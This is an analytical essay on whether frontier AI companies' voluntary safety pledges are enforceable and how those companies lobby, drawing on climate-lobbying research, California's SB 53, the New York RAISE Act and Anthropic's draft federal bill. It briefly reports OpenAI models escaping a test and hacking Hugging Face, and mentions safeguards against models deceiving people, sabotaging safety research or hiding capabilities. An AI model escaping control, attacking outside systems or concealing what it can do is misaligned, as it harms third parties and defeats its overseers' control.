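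Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers have both pledged to be careful. If both keep their word, each expects to gain 6. If one cheats, it gains 9 and the other gains 2. If both cheat, each gains only 4, because an accident becomes more likely. Without a penalty, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up with 4. A penalty of 4 for cheating reduces the cheater's gain to 5 if the other developer is careful and to 0 if the other also cheats, so both keep their word. A penalty of 1 is too small to stop either from cheating.

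AI companies' promises differ from those in the model in two ways: the White House and Seoul commitments carried no penalty, and companies can withdraw promises in their own frameworks before breaking them. In the example, a developer that can freely cancel its pledge will never incur the penalty of 4, so the result is the same as if there were no penalty.

Anthropic's new conditional promises are closer to the model, because they reward competitors for being careful. But Anthropic decides whether its competitors have met the conditions, and nobody can penalise it for deciding wrongly. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a verifiable joint pause by companies in several countries, including the United States and China. The Future of Life Institute notes that neither company defined what would start or end the pause, or who would decide.

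### Enforcing a framework that the company wrote

SB 53 adds the missing penalty, but only for promises in the framework a company publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic, like OpenAI, addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, according to a footnote in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. California would then probably judge Anthropic against those documents rather than the policy, so a company can avoid the law's penalties for breaking its boldest promises by leaving them out of its compliance framework.

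In February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first public accusation under it. The group said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. It was the first model OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

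OpenAI denied the accusation. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this in a safety report published with the model. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but accepted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on indirect tests and expert judgment. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. A lawyer at Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, did not find the wording ambiguous.

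A court might resolve such a dispute either way. Courts often interpret unclear wording in a contract against the party that wrote it, which gives writers a reason to be clear. But when a law imposes penalties, courts often favour the accused, because people should be able to know in advance what the law forbids. If courts applied the second principle to safety frameworks, a company would benefit from writing vaguely, because it could tell the public that it had strict safeguards and then tell the state that they did not apply.

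California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding or fine appears to have followed. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI a second time, saying it had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This claim should be easier to settle, because people can check whether OpenAI published the assessments.

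Official action followed a different incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026), so the investigation may never produce a ruling on what a company owes under a framework it wrote itself.

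Legislators could make these frameworks easier to enforce without writing the safety rules themselves. They could require a company to decide what a threshold means before it tests a model, and to apply any weaker version only to models it starts training after the change. Such a rule would have prevented OpenAI from clarifying its framework in the same week it released the model in question. Outside audits, which Illinois's law requires, could also expose unclear wording before a release.

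## Why a self-regulating firm might lobby for rules, and whether such firms do

A company that has paid for a safeguard its competitors lack often has a commercial reason to support a law requiring that safeguard. The same company may oppose a law that requires slightly more than it already does. Self-governance can therefore lead a firm to support some bills and oppose others, depending on what each would cost the firm and its competitors.

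Almost all the evidence on whether firms behave this way comes from climate policy, where researchers can compare companies' emissions with their lobbying records. Companies that invest in cleaner technology seem to lobby more for climate policy. Public promises are a much weaker guide to how a company lobbies, and many companies that promise to cut their emissions belong to trade associations that oppose climate laws.

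### Four motives and the rules they favour

A firm may support a rule because the rule burdens its competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. A firm can do this without first restraining itself, as the eastern coal producers did when they campaigned for scrubbers. Fixed costs can also make a rule harder on small competitors. A $5 million-a-year compliance team takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $5 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $50 million.

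A firm that has restrained itself may want rules that protect it from being undercut. If a safeguard adds $1 to the cost of each unit, a competitor without it can charge $1 less. A law that requires the safeguard of everyone removes that difference. The firm should care a lot about who the law covers, because exempt newcomers or importers could still undercut it.

Other firms want one predictable rule instead of many, as American chemical manufacturers seem to have done once states began to restrict chemicals. This motive matters only when other rules exist or look likely. It may lead a firm to accept a fairly strict national law if that law overrides local ones and lasts long enough for the firm to plan a factory.

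Executives may also believe that a harm is serious and that voluntary action can't prevent it. Of the four motives, only this one predicts that a firm will support a law that would cost it more than it gains.

| Motive | Rule the firm should support | What the firm should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | One that costs competitors much more than the firm | Exemptions for smaller competitors, or help with their costs |
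| Protection from being undercut | The firm's own standard, applied to everyone | Gaps in coverage and weak enforcement |
| One predictable rule | A national or international rule that overrides local ones | Additional local rules and frequent changes |
| Sincere concern | One strict enough to reduce the harm, whatever the firm does now | A weak rule that blocks a stronger one |

When a firm supports a law that matches its current practice, any of these motives could explain it. The amendments it asks for are better evidence of its motive. A firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs will object to an exemption for small companies even if those companies cause little harm, while a firm with a sincere concern may not mind. A firm can also have mixed motives, since an executive who worries about a harm may invest early in preventing it, which then gives the company a commercial interest in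 a law as well.

### Where support is likely to stop

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm sells 100 units and earns a profit of 8 on each. It already follows a safety standard that its competitors ignore. A law requiring that standard would raise competitors' prices, and the firm would sell 10 more units, adding 80 to its profit. If lobbying for the law costs 50, the firm gains 30 overall.

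Now suppose legislators consider a stricter law that would also add 2 to the firm's own cost per unit. The law would cost the firm 220 on 110 units, more than the 80 it would earn from the extra sales, so the firm opposes it and supports only rules that require no more than it already does.

The firm might still prefer the stricter law if it drove a competitor out of the market. The firm might then sell 150 units at a margin of 6 and earn 900, compared with 880 under the milder law. It might also be able to pass the cost on to customers. If the law raises every firm's costs by 2 and prices rise by 2, the firm still earns 8 on each unit, and its profit falls only if customers buy less.

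A firm may support a law stricter than its own practice if competition is the only thing stopping it from doing more. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry may be an example, but they are easy to make when no such law is close to passing.

Free-riding can also stop firms that support a rule from lobbying for it. Suppose two equal firms already meet the standard and would share the 10 extra sales. Each would gain 40, which is less than the 50 that lobbying costs, so neither lobbies alone. If they split the cost, each pays 25 and gains 15 overall. This is one reason to form a coalition, as Alcoa, BP, Caterpillar, Duke Energy and others did with the US Climate Action Partnership. The partnership published a proposal for a national limit on emissions, and the House of Representatives used it as a model for the climate bill it passed in 2009.

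### Investing first and lobbying afterwards

In these examples the firm already meets the standard when it starts to lobby. It might also adopt the standard because it expects to win a law. In *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, Grey (2017) models two identical polluting firms that first decide whether to buy technology that eliminates their emissions. The government then sets an emissions tax, and each firm offers political donations that depend on the size of the tax. Finally, the firms sell their products.

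If only one firm has bought the technology, a higher tax raises the market price and moves sales to that firm. The clean firm gains more from the increase than the dirty firm loses, so it outbids its competitor for influence. The tax ends up higher than the damage from pollution would justify.

In an example that satisfies Grey's equations, two firms share a market of 100 units, and each unit made with the dirty technology causes 3 in damage. When both firms are dirty, each sells 50 units and earns 62.5. If one firm buys the clean technology and the government sets a tax of 3, the clean firm sells 80 units and earns 160, while the dirty firm sells 20 and earns 10.

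Now suppose the government values a dollar of donations a quarter as much as a dollar of public benefit. Lobbying raises the tax to 4. The clean firm sells 90 units and keeps about 174 after donating 29. Suppose the technology costs 105. Without lobbying, it would raise the firm's profit by only 97.5, so the firm would not buy it. With lobbying, it raises profit by 111, so the firm does. Grey finds that when a firm invests only because it can lobby, society is better off, at least if customers buy about the same amount whatever the price.

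This result probably exaggerates how often lobbying changes an investment. Grey cites an estimate from American trade policy that puts the government's weight on donations at about 0.02, compared with 0.25 in the example. At that weight, the most a firm would pay for the technology rises only from 97.5 to about 98.3. The effect is also weaker if customers buy less when prices rise. Grey also assumes that a government free of lobbying would tax pollution at its full cost, which few governments do.

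Grey's main case is the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed limits on them for years and warned the US Senate of "tremendous economic dislocation". But in March 1988 it called for a complete phase-out. It had already invested in substitutes, and it wanted the controls to be as strong and international as possible so that they would also bind its European competitors, which still opposed them. A DuPont director pointed out that regulation was about to eliminate 70% of a $3 billion market, which created "tremendous market potential" for substitutes.

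DuPont's behaviour fits the model, but Grey argues only that profit was probably one of its reasons. The new evidence of ozone damage may also have influenced the company. DuPont also had less to lose from a stricter rule because the existing treaty put much of its old business at risk.

Other companies have done the same. The German company Henkel developed a phosphate-free detergent, lobbied for limits on phosphates and gained market share in France and Germany in the 1980s. In May 2015 six European oil and gas companies, including BP, Shell and Total, asked the United Nations for a carbon price. A carbon price would cost these companies money, but it would hurt coal more, and coal competes with the gas they sell.

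Grey admits that the model often predicts badly, because polluting industries usually unite against regulation. One possible reason is that firms cooperate in politics through their trade associations instead of competing. Another is that a company may not trust the next government to keep the tax, which makes the investment risky. The firms that would gain may also be small or new, with too little money and too few contacts to outbid established companies.

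The last two reasons apply differently to AI. Companies that make safety commitments have good reason to doubt that a law will last, since one president revoked another's executive order on AI in a day. But the largest frontier developers have money and political contacts, so one that expected to gain from a law could afford to lobby for it.

### When competitors have more to lose

In Grey's model, the clean firm pays no tax. Real rules usually cost every firm something, so a firm that is only slightly better prepared than its competitors may not want them.

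In the textbook model of two firms that choose how much to produce, a rule raises a firm's profit only if it increases the competitor's unit cost by more than twice as much as the firm's own. Suppose each firm has a unit cost of 10, and the market price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Each firm then earns 900. If a rule adds 2 to the better-prepared firm's unit cost and 3 to its competitor's, the better-prepared firm's profit falls to about 880. If the rule instead adds 2 and 6, that firm's profit rises to about 940, because its competitor cuts production and the price goes up.

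A domestic firm is less likely to gain from a rule when some of its competitors are foreign and exempt. If two of four competing firms are exempt, the rule helps one of the domestic firms only if it adds more than four times as much to the other domestic firm's costs as to its own. An American AI developer would have less reason to support a law that did not bind its Chinese competitors.

The 2009 American climate bill known as Waxman-Markey would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. It divided companies within the same industry. Alcoa supported it, while another aluminium producer, Noranda, lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico.

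Electricity supply helps to explain such divisions, because a limit on emissions raises power prices most in areas that burn a lot of coal. Among 8,216 listed American companies, those with more competitors in such areas were more likely to lobby on the bill and publicly support it. An increase of one standard deviation in competitors' exposure to coal was associated with a rise in that likelihood of about 70% relative to the average rate. This is only a correlation, and a company's location is a rough guide to its costs, but it is what one would expect if companies support rules that raise their rivals' costs.

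Firms don't always know in advance which rules will help them. In 2004 Colorado voters required utilities to get some of their power from renewable sources. Xcel Energy, the largest utility, opposed the measure but then found that it could comply easily, while the older gas plants it competed with could not. It gained market share, and in 2007 it supported a stricter requirement. Xcel had not restrained itself before the law required it to, but complying gave it a reason to want a stricter law. A modest first law may therefore create corporate support for a second one.

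Free permits or subsidies that help the least prepared firms comply may soften those firms' opposition to a rule, but they also shrink the advantage that leads better-prepared firms to lobby for it. In the example with unit costs, a subsidy that reduced the weaker firm's added cost from 6 to 3 would turn the better-prepared firm from a supporter into an opponent.

### What lobbying records show

Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2016), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, tested whether both clean and dirty firms lobby. They combined emissions data on 1,141 companies with US federal lobbying reports for 2006 to 2009, when Congress was debating major climate bills. About 14% of the yearly company records showed any lobbying on climate. Among companies that lobbied, those with the lowest and the highest emissions spent the most, after allowing for size, industry and other differences.

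In 2008 Southern Company, a power company that emitted 165 million tons of greenhouse gases, disclosed about $14 million of spending in lobbying reports that mentioned climate. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), another power company, emitted about 4 million tons but disclosed $27 million, and it openly supported a limit on emissions.

The U shape doesn't show what the companies wanted. Lobbying reports don't include this information, so Delmas and colleagues had to infer it from emissions. They also counted all the spending listed in any report that mentioned climate, even if most of the lobbying was about something else.

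The clean side of the U is weaker evidence than it looks, because it must depend on fairly few companies. Lobbying spending was lowest at about 0.8 million tons of emissions, and PG&E emitted five times as much, which puts it on the dirty side. The lobbying companies emitted more than 0.8 million tons on average in every industry except media and property, which supplied only six of the 460 records of climate lobbying.

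Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, tried to separate lobbying for climate policy from lobbying against it. The 2026 version of their study covers American listed companies from 2001 to 2025. They divided the spending in each lobbying report equally among the issues it listed and counted only the share for climate-related issues.

The researchers used executives' political donations to judge whether a company lobbied for or against climate policy. They counted its climate lobbying as opposing climate policy if at least 75% of the executives' donations over three years went to Republicans, and as supporting it if at least 75% went to Democrats. When the executives' donations gave too little information, they used those of the company's lobbyists.

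By this measure, companies that lobbied on climate spent an average of $267,000 a year against climate policy and $195,000 for it. Most companies did not lobby on climate policy. Even among companies that lobbied on some issue, only about 10% of yearly records included lobbying against climate policy and 9% included lobbying for it.

Companies' operations predicted their side fairly well:

- Lobbying against climate policy was higher among companies with more carbon-intensive businesses. An increase of one standard deviation in carbon intensity went with an increase equal to 42% of the average.
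- Lobbying for climate policy was higher among companies with more green patents. An increase of one standard deviation in the green share of a company's patents went with an increase equal to 108% of the average.
- Among electricity producers, those that relied on coal and gas lobbied more against climate policy, and those that relied on nuclear power lobbied more for it. Producers that relied on renewable energy did not lobby more for it, which Leippold and colleagues had not expected.

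Donations are an indirect way to identify a company's position. If executives at innovative companies give to Democrats for reasons unrelated to climate, the method will count their companies' climate lobbying as supportive regardless of what they asked for. Leippold and colleagues checked their classification against companies' survey answers, independent ratings, and lobbying reports that did reveal a position. It predicted all three in the expected direction, so the measure is informative on average, though it may be wrong about any one company.

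Supporting climate policy also doesn't always mean supporting regulation. Lobbying for climate policy peaked in 2022, when Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered about $370 billion in spending and tax credits. A company that wants a subsidy for its batteries may have no interest in a limit on its emissions. The study therefore shows that green companies lobby for policies that benefit them, some of which place no restrictions on anyone.

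Companies that support regulation have not had enough influence to outweigh opponents when the stakes were highest. The Waxman-Markey climate bill died in the Senate, and Leippold and colleagues cite an estimate by Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode that lobbying reduced its chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

Some companies also make their lobbying harder to trace. Leippold and colleagues report in the 2024 version of their study that a search for climate terms would have found 63% of ExxonMobil's spending on lobbying against climate policy in 2009, but only 18% in 2022. They attribute the drop to the company's reports, which increasingly listed bill numbers without describing the subject.

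### Promises are a weaker guide than conduct

Green patents and power plants take years of investment, while a company can announce a climate target quickly. If commercial interest drives lobbying, a company's investments should predict its lobbying position better than its targets do.

In *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023), the think tank InfluenceMap compared 293 large companies' climate targets with their lobbying. It grades companies using their public statements, their submissions to governments, media reports and the positions of their trade associations. It found that 58% of the companies were at risk of "net zero greenwash", meaning they had promised to reach net zero emissions, or something similar, but did not sufficiently support the policies needed to meet the Paris climate agreement.

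The 58% is a share of all 293 companies, including the 13% that had no target to contradict. Among companies with a target, about two-thirds were at risk. But most of these companies had mixed records, supporting some climate policies and appearing not to support others. Only 21.5% of the 293, or about a quarter of those with a target, had positions that clearly conflicted with the Paris goals.

The standard is demanding, because a company could support a modest carbon tax and still get a poor grade for opposing a stricter one. The grades also combine a company's own lobbying with that of its associations. The headline figure can't show whether a promise changes how a company lobbies, since that would require a comparison with similar companies that made no promise.

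Comparing types of target is more useful. About 22 of the companies had a net-zero target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' plans against climate science. Of these, 32% lobbied in line with the Paris Agreement, compared with 5% of companies with other targets. But that 32% is only about seven companies, and companies that choose an outside check may already have been more supportive of climate policy.

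How much a company talked about net zero was almost unrelated to its lobbying grade. InfluenceMap counted the pages on each company's website that used "net zero" or similar terms and found a correlation of 0.11 with the grade, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in grades.

Companies' positions can change within a few years. InfluenceMap's *Significant Jump in Large EU Companies Supporting Climate Policy Since 2019* (2025) covers nearly 200 large European companies. The share that lobbied fully in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C rose from 3% in 2019 to 23% in 2025, and the share that clearly lobbied against it fell from 34% to 13%. These figures aren't comparable with the 58%, which came from a worldwide sample and depended on whether a company had a target.

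The European Union passed many climate laws in those years, so the change may resemble what happened at Xcel. A company that has rebuilt its factories to comply with a law has a reason to keep the law in place. InfluenceMap similarly suggests that long investment cycles make companies less sensitive to short-term politics. The data are also consistent with other explanations, such as pressure from investors or a change in what companies think it is acceptable to say in public.

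A frontier safety framework resembles a climate target more than a green patent, so the climate evidence suggests that having one is a weak predictor of which AI laws a company supports. Spending on security or outside evaluation should be a better predictor, but nobody publishes the figures researchers would need to compare AI developers as they compare power companies.

### Trade associations that oppose what their members support

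Much corporate lobbying goes through trade associations, which can oppose rules that most of their members want. Suppose a rule would cost three of an association's ten members 20 each and benefit the other seven by 5 each. The three would pay up to 60 in total to stop the rule, while the seven would pay at most 35 in total to get it. If the association follows the members with the most at stake, it fights the rule.

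InfluenceMap calls this the "lowest common denominator" effect, and its European data are consistent with the idea. The share of companies lobbying fully in line with the 1.5°C goal rose by 20 percentage points, while the share of industry associations doing so rose by only 10, from 2% to 12%. Associations for heavy industry and transport remained especially resistant. Some of the gap may come from the choice of associations, since a group for oil refiners does not represent software companies.

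Companies and their trade associations also disagree outside climate policy. In 2024 the European Union adopted a law requiring large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. Within months the European Commission proposed weakening it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit, reports that trade associations generally opposed the law more than individual companies did, and lobbied much more intensively. Nestlé, Unilever and L'Oréal publicly disagreed with some of their own associations.

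A company can also benefit from an association's opposition without putting its own name to it. According to Transparency International, seven large oil and gas companies work with 55 business and trade associations in the European Union and hold 16 of 45 seats on association boards. Five of the seven, including BP and Shell, had signed the 2015 letter asking for a carbon price. The board seats make it hard for these companies to disclaim responsibility for their associations' opposition to climate laws, though they don't prove that the companies wanted it.

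Other companies may give lobbying little attention. An InfluenceMap director told Trellis, a sustainable business news site, that Disney had a net-zero goal for its operations and did little climate lobbying of its own. But Disney belonged to the US Chamber of Commerce and the California Chamber of Commerce, both of which lobbied against climate policies, and a Disney executive sat on the California group's board.

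It is hard to say how much this indirect lobbying matters. Leippold and colleagues estimate that it adds about 13% to companies' direct spending against climate policy and 4% to their spending for it. By that estimate, associations account for a fairly small part of the total, but their spending favours opponents of climate policy. The estimate requires strong assumptions. Associations don't have to disclose how much each member contributes, so Leippold and colleagues divided each association's spending among its members according to their revenue. Money is also an incomplete measure of influence, since a legislator may give more weight to a group that claims to represent a whole industry than to any one company.

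Companies could clear up much of this uncertainty by disclosing their lobbying fully, but few do. InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of the world's largest companies reported something about their direct lobbying on climate, but only 15% did so completely and accurately. Nearly 90% disclosed little or nothing meaningful about lobbying through associations.

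A company can sincerely support a rule while belonging to an association that opposes it. It may need the association's help on taxes or trade, or may be trying to change the association's position from within. In 2022, a United Nations expert group recommended that companies with net-zero pledges press their associations to support climate action, and consider leaving if that fails. PG&E left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 over the Chamber's opposition to limits on carbon emissions. Leaving is unusually good evidence of a company's position because the company gives up the association's other services. A company that wants to stay can write to legislators to say which of the association's positions on a bill it rejects.

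## Which AI companies have supported or opposed regulation

Anthropic has backed more AI safety laws than any other leading American developer and has the best independent rating for self-governance. This fits the idea that companies that restrain themselves lobby for rules, but the pattern depends almost entirely on Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind get the same grade as Anthropic for testing their models, yet have resisted state bills that Anthropic supported. Elon Musk, whose company xAI has the lowest rating of the American developers, supported the strictest bill.

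### Positions on five sets of rules

The table covers California's two bills, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's code of practice and proposals for a federal law that would override state AI laws. It uses the companies' own letters and statements where available.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code | Federal override of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | A co-founder criticised an early version; welcomed the final act | Signed | Opposed a ten-year ban on state rules; accepts a narrow override in return for a strong federal law |
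| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse it; praised it once signed | Welcomed the final act | Signed | In favour |
| Google | Opposed | No public endorsement | No clear public position | Signed, with reservations | In favour |
| Meta | Opposed | Did not endorse it; praised it once signed | A group it co-founded campaigned against it | Refused | In favour |
| Microsoft | Preferred national rules | No clear public position | No clear public position | Signed | In favour |
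| xAI | Musk supported it | No clear public position | No clear public position | Signed one chapter | No clear public position |

A company with no public position on a bill may still have lobbied on it through a trade association. Google said little about SB 53, but the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, opposed the bill.

Anthropic's position on SB 1047 changed within a month. On 23 July 2024 it wrote that it could not support the bill as written but would if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety rules beforehand, and it wanted a planned state agency for frontier models dropped. Senator Wiener accepted many of the changes. On 21 August Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Lansing (2026) says in *Anthropic Wants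 To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, which is roughly true of its position in July but not in August.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X in December 2026 that he had concluded Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and Anthropic was not yet large. By his account, he wrote most of the letter asking for amendments, then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. They still found the amended bill too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to concede more. He also says that one investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. A Chinese translation of the post appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

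Some AI safety campaigners thought Anthropic had weakened a good bill. Amodei replies that the original version could never have become law. Nobody can test this, because Newsom vetoed even the amended version. The changes did not win over another large developer, so they failed by Amodei's own standard, although that doesn't show a stronger bill would have done better.

OpenAI told Wiener in August 2024 that rules for frontier AI should come from Congress. A year later, while the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as meeting state requirements if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta had both lobbied against SB 53. Both companies praised the bill after Newsom signed it, but by then opposing it could no longer achieve anything, so their praise is weak evidence of support.

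According to Amodei, Anthropic had drafted a stronger version of SB 53, but the bill's author had to compromise until a second large AI company was at least neutral. If so, one reluctant company influenced the final text more than Anthropic, which endorsed it.

The companies also disagreed about state laws in general. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times. Congress dropped the ban, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with his "minimally burdensome" policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* says that major AI companies, which one interviewee described as "playing Whac-a-Mole at the state level", preferred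 a federal standard, but that only Congress could create a lasting one.

A newer bill in the Massachusetts Senate divides the companies more clearly. It would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about the bill, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Amodei lists Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana among the states where Anthropic has promoted bills stronger than SB 53. He also says Anthropic played a key part in passing Illinois's law, which he considers the strongest in the country.

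### What the companies spend on lobbying

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. Anthropic and OpenAI spent much less, but their spending grew quickly. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly spending rose from $360,000 to $1.6 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

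Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

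These totals are a poor measure of support for safety laws because they include lobbying on other issues. Anthropic lobbied on export controls and cybersecurity as well as safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Earlier in the year, the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Google and Microsoft lobbied on trade, China, taxes and export controls, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*. Meta also has an interest in how its social networks are regulated.

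Some AI companies favour more oversight, according to an article by the Project On Government Oversight. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's campaign spending is the clearest evidence against his claim.

### Campaign money and the November elections

Two groups with opposite aims raised money from the AI industry for the 2026 midterm elections. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. It is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, and it wants a single, light national framework instead of separate state laws. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investor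 Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

Public First Action, led by two former members of Congress, one from each party, supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to the group in February 2026, and its reported donations total $40 million. The first donation was more than five times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Amodei describes this funding as a way to fight Leading the Future. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that he also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards.

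Estimates of the AI industry's total political donations differ because they count different donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors by late September. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, cites a New York Times figure of at least $55.7 million for top AI companies. The Campaign Legal Center total combines money from people who want opposite laws, a division also described in Bond and McDaniel's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, nonetheless treats the donors as one industry buying influence.

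Executives can also take a different side from their company. The Brockmans' donations to Leading the Future were personal, while OpenAI itself welcomed the final RAISE Act. The couple also gave $25 million to a political action committee that supports Trump. A voter or legislator could reasonably assume that a company's president speaks for it, but the donations don't show what the rest of OpenAI's management wanted.

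Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The publication Transformer judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done badly and groups supporting safety rules had done well, but that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results therefore give little support to the idea that Leading the Future's money could buy a Congress opposed to regulation. They are also little evidence that Public First Action's money worked, because many of its candidates may have benefited from a national swing to the Democrats.

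Counting winners is a poor way to measure the effect of campaign money. If a group backs 20 candidates and 18 win, but 17 of those would have won anyway, the money changed one result. Campaign groups also have a reason to back likely winners, who will be more useful to them. The money may have more effect on legislators who never face an attack. A legislator who has seen $10 million spent against a colleague might quietly drop a bill, and that would not show up in election results.

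### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Its main provisions, as described by Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, were:

- **Outside evaluators.** They would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator if the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.
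- **Power to block a model.** Commerce could ask a federal court to stop a model's release or use if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- **Override of state laws.** The federal law would replace some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. It would leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone.

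California's SB 53 uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the disasters that a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government could intervene. It makes sense to require detailed plans only for very large disasters, but a government may have good reason to stop a model that is likely to kill 30 people.

The draft tightened the limit by requiring the danger to be imminent. A model that helps people design biological weapons could be dangerous for months before anyone makes such a weapon. A court that waited for evidence of a particular plot might act too late, especially if the developer had already released the model's weights for anyone to download.

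Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026. Both would require outside evaluation and override the main state laws on frontier AI. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) mainly criticises the draft for setting no standards or licences for evaluators and making it much harder to block a model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

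The rule on fees would not prevent this. Suppose a strict evaluator finds three serious problems and a lenient one finds none. The developer pays both evaluators the agreed fee, as the draft required, but hires only the lenient one next year. Evaluators can foresee this, so they have a reason to be lenient from the start. A licence that the government could withdraw for careless work would give them a reason to be strict.

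The draft required the court to decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the case. But a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had left it out on purpose.

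Hashim's other main complaint is that the law would be hard to strengthen later. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe, and states could not do so instead. The draft would even stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model. The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good provisions on security, on models that escape control and on AI that automates AI research.

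Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's published policy proposal as legislation, and that the text did not contain everything the company wanted. He argued that a court should be able to act fast in an emergency, but that the power to stop a model needed protection against abuse. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation elsewhere. He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down.

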